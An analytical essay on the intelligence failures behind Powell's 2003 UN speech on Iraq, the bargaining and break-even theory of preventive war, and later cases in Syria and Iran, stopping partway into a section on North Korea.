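Powell went to CIA headquarters in Langley every night for several days to question the analysts. Tenet sat with him, and McLaughlin, Libby and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, sometimes joined them. According to Burrough and colleagues, Powell once threw several documents in the air and swore.

State Department officials told the Senate committee that Powell allowed only corroborated intelligence, and that "single source information did not go in the speech". But a CIA analyst and another official who took part said they had never heard of a ban on single sources. At least one single-source claim stayed in the speech. Powell told the Council that "sources" had described a missile brigade hiding launchers and biological warheads in palm groves in western Iraq. The agencies could show the committee only one report of this, dated 11 January 2003, and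 it described the agent in the warheads as unknown.

The review removed some bad material. The CIA had suggested that Powell say the aluminium tubes were so delicate that rolling one under his hand on a table would bend it out of shape. Department of Energy engineers later told the committee that this was false, since the walls were 3.3 mm thick. The CIA had also claimed that Iraq was paying $20 to $35 for each tube when steel ones for rockets cost as little as 50 cents. Iraq had negotiated lower prices, and Pentagon rocket experts said that aluminium was among the cheapest materials for the job. The final text omitted both claims, as well as the story about African uranium, which Bush had used in his State of the Union address eight days earlier.

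### The State Department's memoranda

The State Department's INR reviewed the drafts in writing. Its analysts gave each item one to five stars for its merit as evidence, "not persuasive power", and marked some items or parts of items "weak". In the released text of their first memorandum, dated 31 January, only two passages received five stars. Both dealt with Iraq's past, namely its record of deception and the old gaps in its accounts of biological weapons.

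By the Senate committee's count, INR called 38 items weak or unsubstantiated, and the drafters removed or corrected 28 of them. Some of the 38 were inconsistent with each other. For example, the draft claimed both that Iraqi intelligence officers were posing as weapons scientists in interviews with inspectors and that Iraq was coaching its real scientists for the same interviews. INR pointed out that inspectors who were leading experts in nuclear physics or microbiology would soon expose an impostor.

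On 3 February INR called the new draft "vastly improved" but listed seven remaining problems. The committee judged that the drafters fixed three of them. The other four stayed in:

- Informants' claims appeared as facts, often after the words "we know".
- Iraqis were supposedly driving key files around in cars to keep them from inspectors.
- The missile brigade was hiding biological warheads.
- The tubes were far more precise than American rockets required.

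INR also warned that, on Iraq, "multiple corroboration" hardly guaranteed that a story was authentic. Corroboration was Powell's main test, and a false story could pass it if several people had told it. Cutting the weakest claims also made the rest of the speech look stronger, although nobody had found new evidence for it.

### The mobile laboratories

Powell's most vivid evidence was the eyewitness account of an Iraqi chemical engineer. Powell said the engineer had supervised a mobile plant, was present while it made biological agents, and was at the site in 1998 when an accident killed twelve technicians. He cited three other sources in support. The engineer was Curveball, who had made the story up, and one of the other sources was the former Iraqi major whom the DIA had already declared unreliable.

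INR's reviewers missed that Curveball had been outside Iraq at the time of the accident. The drafters had left the date of the accident blank, and INR filled in the year.

People inside the CIA knew of doubts about Curveball. In the last days of January, its European division e-mailed McLaughlin's executive assistant that the German service could not vouch for Curveball's information and feared he had never had direct access to what he described. The division was also unsure where he was. According to the commission's *Case Study*, another officer wrote to one of McLaughlin's aides to pass on Drumheller's concerns, including his remark that the Germans thought Curveball was a "flake".

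On 4 February the doctor who had met Curveball objected to all the sources for the mobile plants. He said the major was "the Vanity Fair source", who had told his story to that magazine, and "was deemed a fabricator". The deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force, who met the doctor that evening, later told the Senate committee that he had thought "fabricator" was an exaggeration and had assumed WINPAC would know of any formal notice.

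Powell gave up the claim in stages. In early April 2004 he conceded that the evidence no longer appeared to have been "that solid" (Wendler, 2004, *Powell's Unsound German Sources*).

### The tubes and the magnets

Powell told the Council that experts disagreed about the aluminium tubes, but argued that the tubes were made to a precision far beyond American requirements for comparable rockets. INR had warned two days earlier that this claim was wrong. The Mark 66, a 70 mm American rocket fired from aircraft, used the same alloy and had similar tolerances. The CIA preferred a comparison with the Astros, a ground-launched rocket with looser tolerances. INR replied that the Astros did not use high-strength aluminium, and that Iraq had copied its own rocket from an Italian one fired from aircraft. INR would still have accepted a statement that Iraq's tolerances were suspiciously tight. That was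 true, and the Iraq Survey Group later had some trouble explaining it.

Powell also made a point about magnets that had not appeared in earlier assessments. Iraq wanted a factory to make magnets of 20 to 30 grams, and he said that its centrifuges before the 1991 war had used magnets of the same weight. Department of Energy engineers told the committee that the match meant nothing, because Iraq's old magnets of about 24 grams contained samarium and cobalt, while the planned factory would have made a weaker kind from aluminium, nickel and cobalt. Iraq's old magnets of that weaker kind weighed 60 grams. The old centrifuge was also 146 mm across, so nobody could have built it from 81 mm tubes.

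### Chemical sites and decontamination trucks

Powell's satellite images showed real places and trucks, but several of his statements about the images went further than the underlying reports. The comparisons below come from the Senate committee, and most are about the ammunition depot at Al Musayyib.

| What Powell told the Council | What the agencies had |
|---|---|
| Iraq had moved chemical weapons through Al Musayyib for at least three years. | Signs of possible shipments in spring 2002 only. |
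| A human source confirmed that chemical weapons moved there at the time of the image. | One report of possible movements between August and November 2002. |
| Iraq had scraped away the topsoil to hide traces of chemical weapons. | A report that depots commonly do this to prevent fires, though it could also hide traces. |
| A truck convoy at a vaccine institute, two days before inspections resumed, was something "we almost never see". | A disagreement among image analysts, several of whom thought the activity was routine. |

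The speechwriters introduced the exaggeration about the three years when they rewrote what the CIA had told them, turning evidence of "movement activity" at the site since 1999 into three years of chemical shipments. The analyst who thought the convoy at the vaccine institute was routine had told his supervisors informally, but he considered the disagreement minor until he heard Powell use the images. His agency had no procedure for settling such disputes.

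INR had also warned the drafters that a "decontamination vehicle" was a water truck with ordinary uses. Iraq had told UN inspectors that it was moving conventional explosives at one of the sites in an exercise, and INR thought this might be true because a fire truck would normally be present. The image stayed in the speech. The later re-examination of Al Musayyib supported the innocent explanation of such trucks.

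Another of Powell's claims about chemical weapons matched its sources but was still misleading. He said that Saddam had recently authorised field commanders to use chemical weapons, and the committee found this claim in reports received after the NIE. But Iraq had no usable stockpile. Checking a speech against intelligence reports can show that the speaker quoted them correctly, but not that the informants were right.

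### The intercepted conversations

Powell played recordings of conversations between Iraqi officers that seemed self-explanatory. In one, the officers worried about what to tell inspectors who saw a "modified vehicle". INR thought the conversation was almost conclusive evidence that Iraq was hiding a prohibited vehicle, but presumed that it was prohibited under the rules of the UN's oil-for-food programme, which controlled Iraq's trade.

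To protect intelligence sources, the drafters then cut words from the transcript that identified what the vehicle was associated with. Censors have blacked out those words in INR's memorandum, but its analysts explained that the cut made them "somewhat uncomfortable" because the shortened text suggested equipment for longer-range missiles, while the evidence pointed more towards anti-aircraft missiles, which Iraq was allowed to have. The more alarming reading was possible, since the company linked to the vehicle had worked on longer-range missiles in the past, but the Council heard only the shortened text.

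In another recording, an officer ordered a colleague to remove the expression "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. Powell treated this as concealment, but Iraq had no nerve agents and was trying to avoid any mention of them.

INR also urged the drafters not to play an intercept about the tubes, calling it "taken out of context" and "highly misleading". The Los Angeles Times could not establish what the intercept contained. In the speech, Powell cited other intercepts, about Iraqi companies seeking machines to balance centrifuge rotors.

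### Al-Qaeda

The section on terrorism caused the longest quarrel. Cheney's staff pressed Powell to include the report that Mohamed Atta had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague, but Powell cut it at the last rehearsal in Langley. Burrough and colleagues report that the CIA called Wilkerson at the team's New York hotel at two in the morning on the day of the speech, because Tenet was worried that the team had cut too much about terrorism and wanted to see the text again. Libby tried to reach Wilkerson moments before Powell began to speak, but Wilkerson did not take the call.

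Powell still described a "sinister nexus" between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The CIA gave the Senate committee 64 reports to support this part of the speech, and the committee concluded in 2004 that terrorism and regional analysts had checked it carefully. INR wrote a separate memorandum on the subject, but the CIA never received it.

The checking did not prevent a serious error. Powell told the Council that a captured al-Qaeda operative had described Iraqi training in chemical and biological weapons. The DIA had suspected a year before the speech that the prisoner was misleading his interrogators, as the committee disclosed in its second report in September 2006. The prisoner withdrew the story in 2004.

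### Why the doubts did not reach Powell

The doubts about Curveball stalled partly because the question changed as they moved up the CIA. Operations officers were asking whether he was lying. By 3 February, McLaughlin's executive assistant was asking where Curveball was and how Germany would react in the days after the speech, to avoid "unwelcome surprises" such as a public statement by Curveball or press reports about his credibility. Reassurance that the speech would not lead to embarrassment would not have made the evidence any better.

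Secrecy also kept a warning about the Iraqi major from reaching the people reviewing the speech. A Defense HUMINT official at the review knew that the DIA had disowned the major, and could have had him removed from the speech. But the official had not seen the speech before he arrived, and nobody discussed the major by name. The text was worded to protect the major's identity, so it did not show that he was a Defense HUMINT source.

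Powell was also questioning people about their own work. WINPAC had put Curveball's reports into the NIE, and McLaughlin asked a WINPAC analyst when he wanted reassurance. The task force's deputy chief thought the CIA's biological weapons analysts had already dealt with the doctor's objections, and told the Senate committee they had "heard it and heard it and heard it". INR was the agency most likely to object, but Wilkerson said in The Real News Network's *Before Powell's UN presentation I wrote my resignation but didn't submit it* that he had none of its people with him. At least one INR reviewer did see the draft at the CIA on 3 February, two days before the speech.

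Analysts' approval of their own judgments is weak evidence that those judgments are true, as some invented figures show. Suppose analysts would approve one of their own judgments 95 per cent of the time if it was true and 90 per cent if it was false. Their approval would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, and should raise a listener's confidence from 50 per cent to only about 51. An outsider who could read the source's file might approve a true judgment 90 per cent of the time and a false one 30 per cent. That approval would have a ratio of 3, and should raise the listener's confidence from 50 per cent to 75. Powell held many hours of meetings, but most of the approval he received came from analysts reviewing their own judgments.

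Powell also recalls having only about four days to redo the case. He asked for a delay, but Bush had already announced the date and the UN had scheduled the speech. On 1 February the space shuttle Columbia broke up, and Wilkerson lost his White House helpers while they dealt with the disaster. A week's delay would have let Powell learn what UN inspectors found on 8 February at the site of Curveball's supposed plant, though analysts might have explained that away, as they had done with the wall.

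### What the participants said afterwards

Tenet and McLaughlin deny having been warned, and both told the commission that they would have acted on any such warning before the speech. Their denials are hard to reconcile with the e-mails to McLaughlin's staff, and Prados concludes that the two men at least failed to resolve the questions about Curveball. When the Senate committee asked Tenet about the doctor's concerns, he said that they should have been "up on the table" but never got there.

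Powell said in May 2004 that the sourcing had been wrong and "in some cases deliberately misleading". According to the Los Angeles Times, he learned of the doctor's warnings only when Tenet contacted him shortly before the Senate report came out that July. In his memoir he accepts that the speech is a blot on his record, but recalls that the rushed timetable had not deeply troubled him. In The New York Times' *Colin Powell Still Wants Answers* (2020), he said he had not felt able to refuse: "I knew I didn't have any choice."

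Wilkerson remembers more alarm. He wrote a resignation letter before the speech but did not submit it, and he told CNN's *Dead Wrong* (2006) that the episode was a low point for him. He later blamed Cheney's aides for insisting on highly dubious reports, according to Common Dreams' *Colin Powell Got Snookered at CIA* (2009). Their pressure explains the fights over al-Qaeda better than it explains the use of Curveball, whose reports came from German intelligence and were backed by the CIA's own analysts.

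Accounts also differ over why the White House picked Powell. Burrough and colleagues report that a few days before the speech, Cheney told Powell that his poll ratings were in the 70s and he could "afford to lose a few points". In the Miller Center's *Interview with Colin L. Powell and Richard L. Armitage* (2020), recorded in 2017, Powell remembered a similar remark by Cheney but was not sure it was about the speech.

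### What the speech achieved

Powell certainly had public credibility before the speech. The CNN analyst Peter Bergen cites a Gallup poll in which 63 per cent of Americans trusted Powell on Iraq policy and 24 per cent trusted Bush. Because the poll preceded the speech, it cannot show how many minds he changed. The historian Prados calls the speech the administration's most powerful public argument for war, but this is his judgment rather than a measurement.

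On the afternoon of Powell's speech, Veteran Intelligence Professionals for Sanity, a group of former intelligence officers, sent Bush an assessment that graded Powell "C", mainly for leaving out context. One member, McGovern (2023), writes in *Iraq War 20 Years* that they should have given Powell a failing grade.

Powell did not persuade the Security Council to authorise an invasion. France, Russia and Germany still wanted the inspections to continue, and Blix and ElBaradei disputed parts of the American case in their reports over the next five weeks. In March the United States and Britain gave up seeking a further resolution and went to war without one.

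## Deciding on preventive war when the estimate may be wrong

The United States and Britain had a confident estimate but no proof when they invaded Iraq. Some political scientists argue that a government in that position can have good reasons to attack.

### Why a state might attack on a guess

War destroys things both sides value, so both would usually do better to agree in advance on roughly the outcome fighting would produce. Many scholars therefore treat war as a failure of bargaining. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe this change of approach as a revolution in the theory of war. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that if one state is growing stronger, bargaining can fail even when both states understand each other perfectly. The rising state cannot commit to keeping today's bargain once it has the power to demand a better one.

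Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's. Having all of it for ever is then worth 10. The stronger state would win a war today 80 per cent of the time, and each side would lose 2 by fighting. The stronger state can expect 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 from war, and the weaker one 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0. Both would prefer a permanent split of 70 to 30, worth 7 and 3.

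But next year the weaker state's chance of winning will rise from 20 per cent to 70. Its rival could then expect only 1 from fighting, and would have to accept a tenth of the prize. Even if the rising state gave up everything for the first year, peace would be worth only 1.9 to its rival. The rival does better by attacking now. Fearon's general condition for such an attack is:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

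Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the declining state's losses from war, and *δ* is the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's (0.9 in the example). Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, and need not expect anyone to attack it.

Fearon's model takes the growth in power as given, whereas a government chooses whether to start a weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, built that choice into the theory:

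1. A state decides whether to pay for a weapons programme that will make it much stronger, but only after a delay.
2. Its rival may or may not detect the programme.
3. The rival decides whether to attack before the weapons are ready.

If a rival is certain to detect any programme, it can deter a state from starting one by threatening to attack. Peace then holds however much the programme would shift the balance of power. If the programme might go unnoticed, the threat is less effective, and the state would be tempted to arm in secret if the rival never attacked without proof. The rival knows this, so it may attack without proof, and it will sometimes attack a state that has no programme. War becomes more likely as detection gets worse, and as the feared shift in power grows relative to what the rival would lose by stopping it.

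*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro 2013), a written exchange with the political scientist David Lake, argues that a nuclear weapon would have protected Saddam from any attempt to overthrow him, and that American leaders expected to defeat a non-nuclear Iraq with few losses. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made those leaders more afraid of what a hostile state might do with such weapons, and less confident that their agencies would notice a threat in time. The United States had less reason to attack North Korea, even though it actually had a nuclear programme. North Korea could have inflicted heavy damage on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons, and a nuclear weapon would have changed less there because Washington already had few ways to use force against it.

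In the model, inspections are also useful for more than finding weapons. A contributor to Duck of Minerva points out that inspectors rule out the cheapest places to hide a programme. This makes arming more expensive, so a promise not to arm is easier to believe.

### What the theory leaves out

Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, agrees that Iraq could not credibly promise to stay disarmed, but he thinks bargaining theory omits much of what caused the war. Bush and his advisers believed that Saddam was uniquely evil, both governments formed "self-deluding beliefs and expectations", and Washington ignored what it would cost to govern Iraq afterwards. In the exchange, Lake added that nearly everyone, including everyone in the administration, was convinced Iraq was developing the weapons, and he therefore questioned whether uncertainty could explain the war.

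Debs and Monteiro replied that officials were not certain Iraq was arming, but could not rule it out or be sure of detecting it in time. They conceded that the administration had demanded an exceptionally high standard of proof that Iraq had no weapons. They still denied that misperception was necessary for the war, since many politicians outside the administration also supported the war.

That support is weak evidence, because most of those politicians were relying on the same estimate and had heard the administration's public claims. Lake's account is also weak where he says Saddam made no attempt to show that he was disarmed, because in early 2003 Iraq was destroying missiles and digging up old bombs for the inspectors. Debs and Monteiro show how a government with certain beliefs about the threat and the cost of war could reasonably attack without proof. Lake objects that Washington had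 formed those beliefs badly, a problem the model cannot correct for.

### A break-even rule

A homeowner suspects a leak under her kitchen floor. Taking up the floor will cost £1,000, whether or not there is a leak. If there is one, the builder has an even chance of fixing it in time to prevent £4,000 of damage, so taking up the floor saves her £2,000 on average. If there isn't, it saves her nothing. It is worth doing only if she thinks a leak is more than 50 per cent likely.

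The same reasoning applies to a strike on a suspected weapons programme. Let *p* be the probability that the programme exists and *C* the cost of the strike, which the attacker pays either way. If the programme is real, the strike has a probability *q* of stopping it, and stopping it averts harm *H*. The expected benefit is *p* × *q* × *H*, so the strike pays only if

p > C ÷ (q × H)

The threshold is 50 per cent when *C* is 1, *q* is 0.5 and *H* is 4, but it varies widely with those values.

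| Situation | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Starting case: C = 1, q = 0.5, H = 4 | 50% |
| The strike costs half as much | 25% |
| The strike costs twice as much | 100% |
| The strike would succeed 90 per cent of the time | 28% |
| The programme would do twice as much harm | 25% |

Suppose a strike would prevent 2 units of harm if the suspected programme exists, and none if it doesn't. A government that expects the strike itself to do 0.5 units of harm, when it will really do 1, will attack at any probability above 25 per cent, although it should wait until the probability passes 50 per cent. If the strike will really do 2 units of harm, it brings no net benefit even when the programme certainly exists. Misjudging the harm a war will do can therefore be as damaging as misjudging whether the weapons exist.

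*H* also depends on probability, since a country with a nuclear weapon may never use it or gain much from it. If the harm from the worst outcome is 40, but deterrence would prevent that outcome nine times in ten, *H* is 4. Leaders who consider only the worst outcome will set *H* at 40 and attack far too readily.

The rule shows how sure a government needs to be. If the threshold is 85 per cent, an estimate that a programme "probably" exists is not enough. The rule does not give the value of *p*, however, and Friedman observes in *War and Chance* that the most important judgments in international politics also tend to be the most subjective.

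### What waiting is worth

The rule compares striking now with never striking, but a government can usually also investigate further and decide later. Suppose it puts the chance that a programme exists at 60 per cent, and the other numbers are the same as in the starting case. Striking now is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 0.2, so it looks worthwhile.

Now suppose that a few months of inspections would find a real programme 70 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. The inspectors have a 42 per cent chance of finding one, and a strike would then be worth 1, because the government would no longer risk hitting nothing. If they find nothing, the probability that a programme exists falls to about 31 per cent and the government holds off. Waiting is therefore worth 0.42, more than twice as much as striking at once. Even if the delay cut the strike's chance of success from 50 per cent to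 40, waiting would be worth 0.25, still more than striking at once.

In March 2003 the case for waiting was stronger than in this example. Inspectors were already at work, Blix had asked for months more, and US intelligence estimated that Iraq was probably years away from a nuclear weapon. The best argument against waiting is that Iraq had admitted the inspectors only because an invasion force was gathering nearby, and the United States could not keep that force there indefinitely. This was a real drawback of delay, but it had to be weighed against the harm of a war, which the administration had badly misjudged.

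### The "one percent" argument

The journalist Ron Suskind reported in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that in November 2001 Cheney heard that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. Cheney reportedly said that if there was even a 1 per cent chance of this, the government had to treat it as a certainty when deciding how to respond. Debs and Monteiro call the invasion of Iraq the prime example of this doctrine in use.

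Under the break-even rule, a threshold of 1 per cent makes sense only if *q* × *H* is at least a hundred times *C*. That may well be true of questioning a few scientists, where *C* is small and success could prevent the destruction of a city. It is much less plausible for an invasion. In the starting case, a strike at a probability of 1 per cent would have an expected benefit of 0.02, compared with a *C* of 1.

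The doctrine also ignores unlikely disasters that an attack might cause. If a 1 per cent chance of an Iraqi bomb counts as a certainty, so should a 1 per cent chance that the invasion will start a regional war. A government that applied the doctrine consistently would have no way to decide whether to invade.

### What the Iraq war cost

Estimates of the war's death toll vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Some count only violent deaths. Others estimate excess deaths, meaning all deaths beyond the number expected at the pre-war death rate, including deaths caused by failed hospitals or water supplies. Spagat (2024), in *The violent death toll from the Iraq War*, compared the main sources on violent deaths. Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation*, surveyed 2,000 households to estimate excess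 deaths. Iraq Body Count's *The public record of violent deaths following the 2003 invasion of Iraq* keeps a running total based mainly on media reports.

| Source | Period | Deaths | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Living Conditions Survey | March 2003 to May 2004 | 24,000 war-related | 18,000 to 29,000 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | March 2003 to June 2006 | 151,000 violent | 104,000 to 223,000 |
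| Burnham survey (2006), as recalculated by Spagat | March 2003 to June 2006 | 670,000 violent | 440,000 to 940,000 |
| Hagopian and colleagues | March 2003 to June 2011 | 405,000 excess | 48,000 to 751,000 |
| Iraq Body Count | Since March 2003 | 300,000 violent, including combatants | 187,499 to 211,046 documented civilians |

Spagat rejects the Burnham survey, whose lead researcher was censured by an American professional association for refusing to disclose his methods. He also rejects a poll that put violent deaths at over a million. He finds the better sources consistent, and concludes that Iraq Body Count's figures are a good guide once they include combatants. Hagopian and colleagues' estimate has a very wide range because the households they surveyed reported only 383 deaths of any kind over about ten years. When they allowed for families who had left the country, their central estimate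 rose to nearly half a million.

Many of these people died in the violence that followed the collapse of the Iraqi state. Households in the Hagopian survey blamed coalition forces for 35 per cent of violent deaths and militias and criminals for 43 per cent. About 4,500 American service members also died.

The financial cost also far exceeded officials' forecasts. In September 2002 Lawrence Lindsey, Bush's chief economic adviser, suggested $100 billion to $200 billion. In December the White House budget director, Mitch Daniels, put it at $50 billion to $60 billion. In 2023 the Costs of War project at Brown University calculated that the United States had spent about $1.8 trillion on its wars in Iraq and Syria, or $2.9 trillion including veterans' care up to 2050. The $1.8 trillion is nine times Lindsey's upper figure and 30 times Daniels's. Some of it paid for fighting Islamic State after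 2014, so not all of it can be attributed to the original decision to invade.

Planners gave little thought to what would follow the fighting. According to an extract from the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Wars End*, no officer at the headquarters was prepared to argue for diverting resources from the coming battle to problems that might never arise. When an interviewer asked Lieutenant General James Conway, whose marines helped capture Baghdad, whether post-war planning always suffers this way, he replied, "you shoot the wolf closer to the sled." Lake suspects the omission was partly deliberate, because an honest estimate would have reduced public support for the war.

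### Whether correct intelligence would have prevented the war

The break-even rule assumes that the only benefit of attacking is stopping a weapons programme. If leaders also want to overthrow the government for other reasons, they will subtract the value of doing so from the cost of attacking. Once that value exceeds the cost, the threshold falls below zero and they will attack regardless of the intelligence. Historians and political scientists disagree about whether Bush was in that position.

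In *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* (2019), Ahsan Butt argues that the Bush administration wanted to demonstrate American power after 11 September, and that defeating the Taliban in Afghanistan was not enough. Iraq was a suitable target, in his view, because it was weak and already hostile. The alleged weapons served mainly to justify the war, and if the estimate had been accurate, officials would have looked for another justification.

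The historian Melvyn Leffler interviewed many of the officials for *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023). He concludes that Bush genuinely feared another attack, possibly with weapons from Iraq, and was also too confident in American power. He thinks Bush hoped for some time that threats alone would make Saddam give way. If Leffler is right, clear evidence that Iraq had no weapons would have removed much of the reason for war. But Leffler relies heavily on the memories of people who had reason to describe their motives as defensive.

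Jervis doubts that better intelligence would have changed the policy. He thinks careful analysts would have written a less certain estimate, and that the administration would have gone to war anyway.

The participants disagree as well. In December 2008 Bush said it was hard to speculate about whether he would have gone to war if the intelligence had been right. His political adviser Karl Rove wrote in a 2010 memoir that he doubted the war would have happened, because Congress would probably not have authorised it. Blair told the BBC in December 2009 that he would still have thought it right to remove Saddam, but would have needed different arguments.

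Whether better intelligence would have prevented the war depends on how much the agencies could have known. A more cautious estimate would probably not have stopped it, since Bush and Blair already accepted a good deal of risk and Congress was inclined to support them. Firm knowledge that Iraq had disarmed probably would have stopped it, at least in 2003, even if Butt is right about Bush's motives. Blair's legal case rested on UN resolutions about disarmament, and many members of Congress had voted for the war because of the weapons. But no agency could have known for certain in October 2002 that Iraq had disarmed. Letting the inspections continue was the best chance of getting closer to certainty.

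### Syria, 2007

Bush faced a similar choice in 2007, with better evidence. That spring, Israeli officials brought the White House photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. The building closely resembled a North Korean reactor that makes plutonium for weapons. Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, asked Bush to bomb it.

American agencies had high confidence that the building was a nuclear reactor, but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. They had found no plant for separating plutonium from the reactor's fuel and no sign of work on a warhead. In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), Bush recalls telling Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his agencies said there was a weapons programme. He proposed diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Cheney argued for a strike, but by his own account no other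 senior official in the room agreed. Israel destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it had very likely been a reactor.

The agencies had separately assessed what the facility was and what it was for, two questions they had confused over Iraq's aluminium tubes. But their low confidence that there was a weapons programme reflected the quality of the evidence and did not mean that a programme was unlikely. The reactor was not set up to generate electricity and was poorly suited to research, so it had few plausible peaceful uses. Bush could reasonably have asked his analysts how probable a weapons programme was.

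Israel and the United States could also have agreed about the probability and still made different choices. Suppose both put the chance of a weapons programme at 40 per cent and thought a strike would succeed 90 per cent of the time and avert 4 units of harm when it did. If striking would do Israel 0.5 units of harm, it should attack when the probability is above 14 per cent. If striking would do the United States 2 units of harm, its threshold is 56 per cent, so at 40 per cent only Israel should attack. The United States had some reason to expect more harm from a strike, because it had a large army in neighbouring Iraq and little credibility on secret weapons. Israel probably also thought that a Syrian bomb would harm it more than it would harm the United States.

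The target also favoured a strike. It was a single isolated building, and because the reactor was not yet running, bombing it would not spread radioactive material. Every month of waiting brought the reactor closer to starting up. Iraq in 2003 had no such target, because nobody knew where the supposed programmes were.

### Iran, June 2025

In March 2025 US agencies reported that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Just Security's *Why War?* argues that American and Israeli analysts mostly had the same facts but disagreed about what Iran intended.

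| Evidence | American agencies, March 2025 | Israeli intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent | Iran could make weapons material quickly, but had not decided to build a weapon | Part of a dash for the bomb |
| Work on weapons | Khamenei had not reauthorised it | Scientists were secretly developing all the components |
| Setbacks to Iran's allies, such as Hezbollah | Probably increased the pressure on Khamenei to reauthorise it | Had already persuaded Iran to hurry |

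Nobody seriously disputed that Iran had highly enriched uranium. The IAEA reported in May that Iran had about 409 kg enriched to 60 per cent, up from 275 kg in February, which was enough for nine weapons if enriched further. The DIA thought Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon in less than a week. European governments said the programme went well beyond any credible civilian purpose.

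This was strong evidence that Iran wanted to be able to build a weapon quickly, but weaker evidence that it had decided to build one, because a government that wanted only a bargaining chip might have enriched just as much uranium. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Behind the Strike*, Iran had stepped up its nuclear work in retaliation after the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement. Israel's claims about a uranium metal core and a neutron initiator (a part that helps start the explosion) would have been much better evidence of a decision, but Israel did not publish enough for outsiders to check them.

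John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, argued that Khamenei's intentions no longer mattered much. He compared Iran to a football team that had marched 99 yards to the one-yard line, and said it would be absurd to claim that the team did not mean to score. His comparison shows why waiting can be dangerous when the last step is short. But unlike a football team that stops short of the goal line, a country can gain from being close to a nuclear weapon without building one.

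Donald Trump said of the March testimony by Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, "I don't care what she said." On 20 June Gabbard said that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish assembling one. Because of that condition, her statement was consistent with the March judgment, though many people took it as a reversal.

The Cipher Brief argues that either Western agencies had missed a secret weapons programme or leaders had politicized the intelligence to justify a war they already wanted. Israel and Trump may instead have been willing to attack at a lower probability than the agencies would have needed to conclude that there was a weapons programme. A government that attacks at a 20 per cent chance of such a programme does not contradict analysts who think one is unlikely.

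Whether such a low threshold was justified depends largely on *q*. In 2013 Debs and Monteiro, whose theory explains why states attack on suspicion, opposed a strike on Iran. They expected it to have serious drawbacks and thought Iran would then continue its programme, perhaps with more determination. After the 2025 strikes, Trump spoke of "total obliteration", while a preliminary DIA report estimated, with low confidence, that the American bombing had delayed Iran's programme by months. American and Israeli officials soon gave more favourable assessments, but eight months later the two countries attacked Iran again.

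### Iran, February 2026

The second war began with strikes that killed Khamenei and about 40 other officials while Iran and the United States were in talks on the nuclear programme. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from a British defence institute, reports that US officials questioned the administration's claim that Iran was on the brink of a nuclear capability. It adds that American assessments gave 2035 as the earliest date for a usable Iranian intercontinental missile, if Iran chose to start work on one.

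Most of the reported warnings were about what an attack would achieve. The National Intelligence Council judged that even a large assault would probably not bring down Iran's regime, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Like Iraq, key intelligence before Iran strikes was ignored*. The CIA thought hardliners from the Revolutionary Guards might replace Khamenei. When Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, presented a plan that included regime change, Ratcliffe reportedly called that part "farcical". The agencies also warned that Iran could threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. After the strikes, Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him and the regime stayed in control.

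Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* concludes that the failure lay in Trump's decision, not in the analysis. It calls the problem "permission capture", in which a president receives sound intelligence but gives more weight to people who make action seem easy. It rejects the more forgiving view that Trump made a defensible choice between conflicting opinions, because most of his senior security advisers had dismissed the idea of regime change outright.

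This argument is convincing about regime change, where the warnings were blunt and events have so far supported them, but less conclusive about the decision as a whole. Much of the evidence comes from leaks by officials who had reason to distance themselves from the war. A president might also have thought that damaging Iran's missiles and nuclear sites justified the war's likely harm even if the regime survived. In that case he needed an honest estimate of that harm, and the agencies had apparently given him much of it.

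## What other governments learned from the invasion

Critics of the Iraq war often say that it taught hostile governments to build nuclear weapons faster, because only a nuclear-armed state is safe from invasion. Bush and Cheney said instead that it had frightened Libya into giving up its weapons programmes. North Korea, Libya and Iran are the main test cases. All three had nuclear programmes before 2003 and were under other pressures at the time.

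### North Korea

On 10 January 2003, almost ten weeks before the invasion, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to build nuclear weapons. It claimed it could leave the next day because it had used up nearly all of the three-month notice period during an earlier withdrawal in the 1990s. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, the general view was that the withdrawal would take effect on 10 April.

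The invasion therefore cannot have caused the withdrawal, although the threat of one might have contributed. Bush had named North Korea alongside Iraq and Iran in his "axis of evil" speech of January 2002. That November Kim Jong-il, North Korea's leader, sent Bush a private message offering talks if the United States "recognizes our sovereignty and assures non-aggression", according to the political scientists Jentleson and Whytock (2005), in *Who "Won" Libya?*

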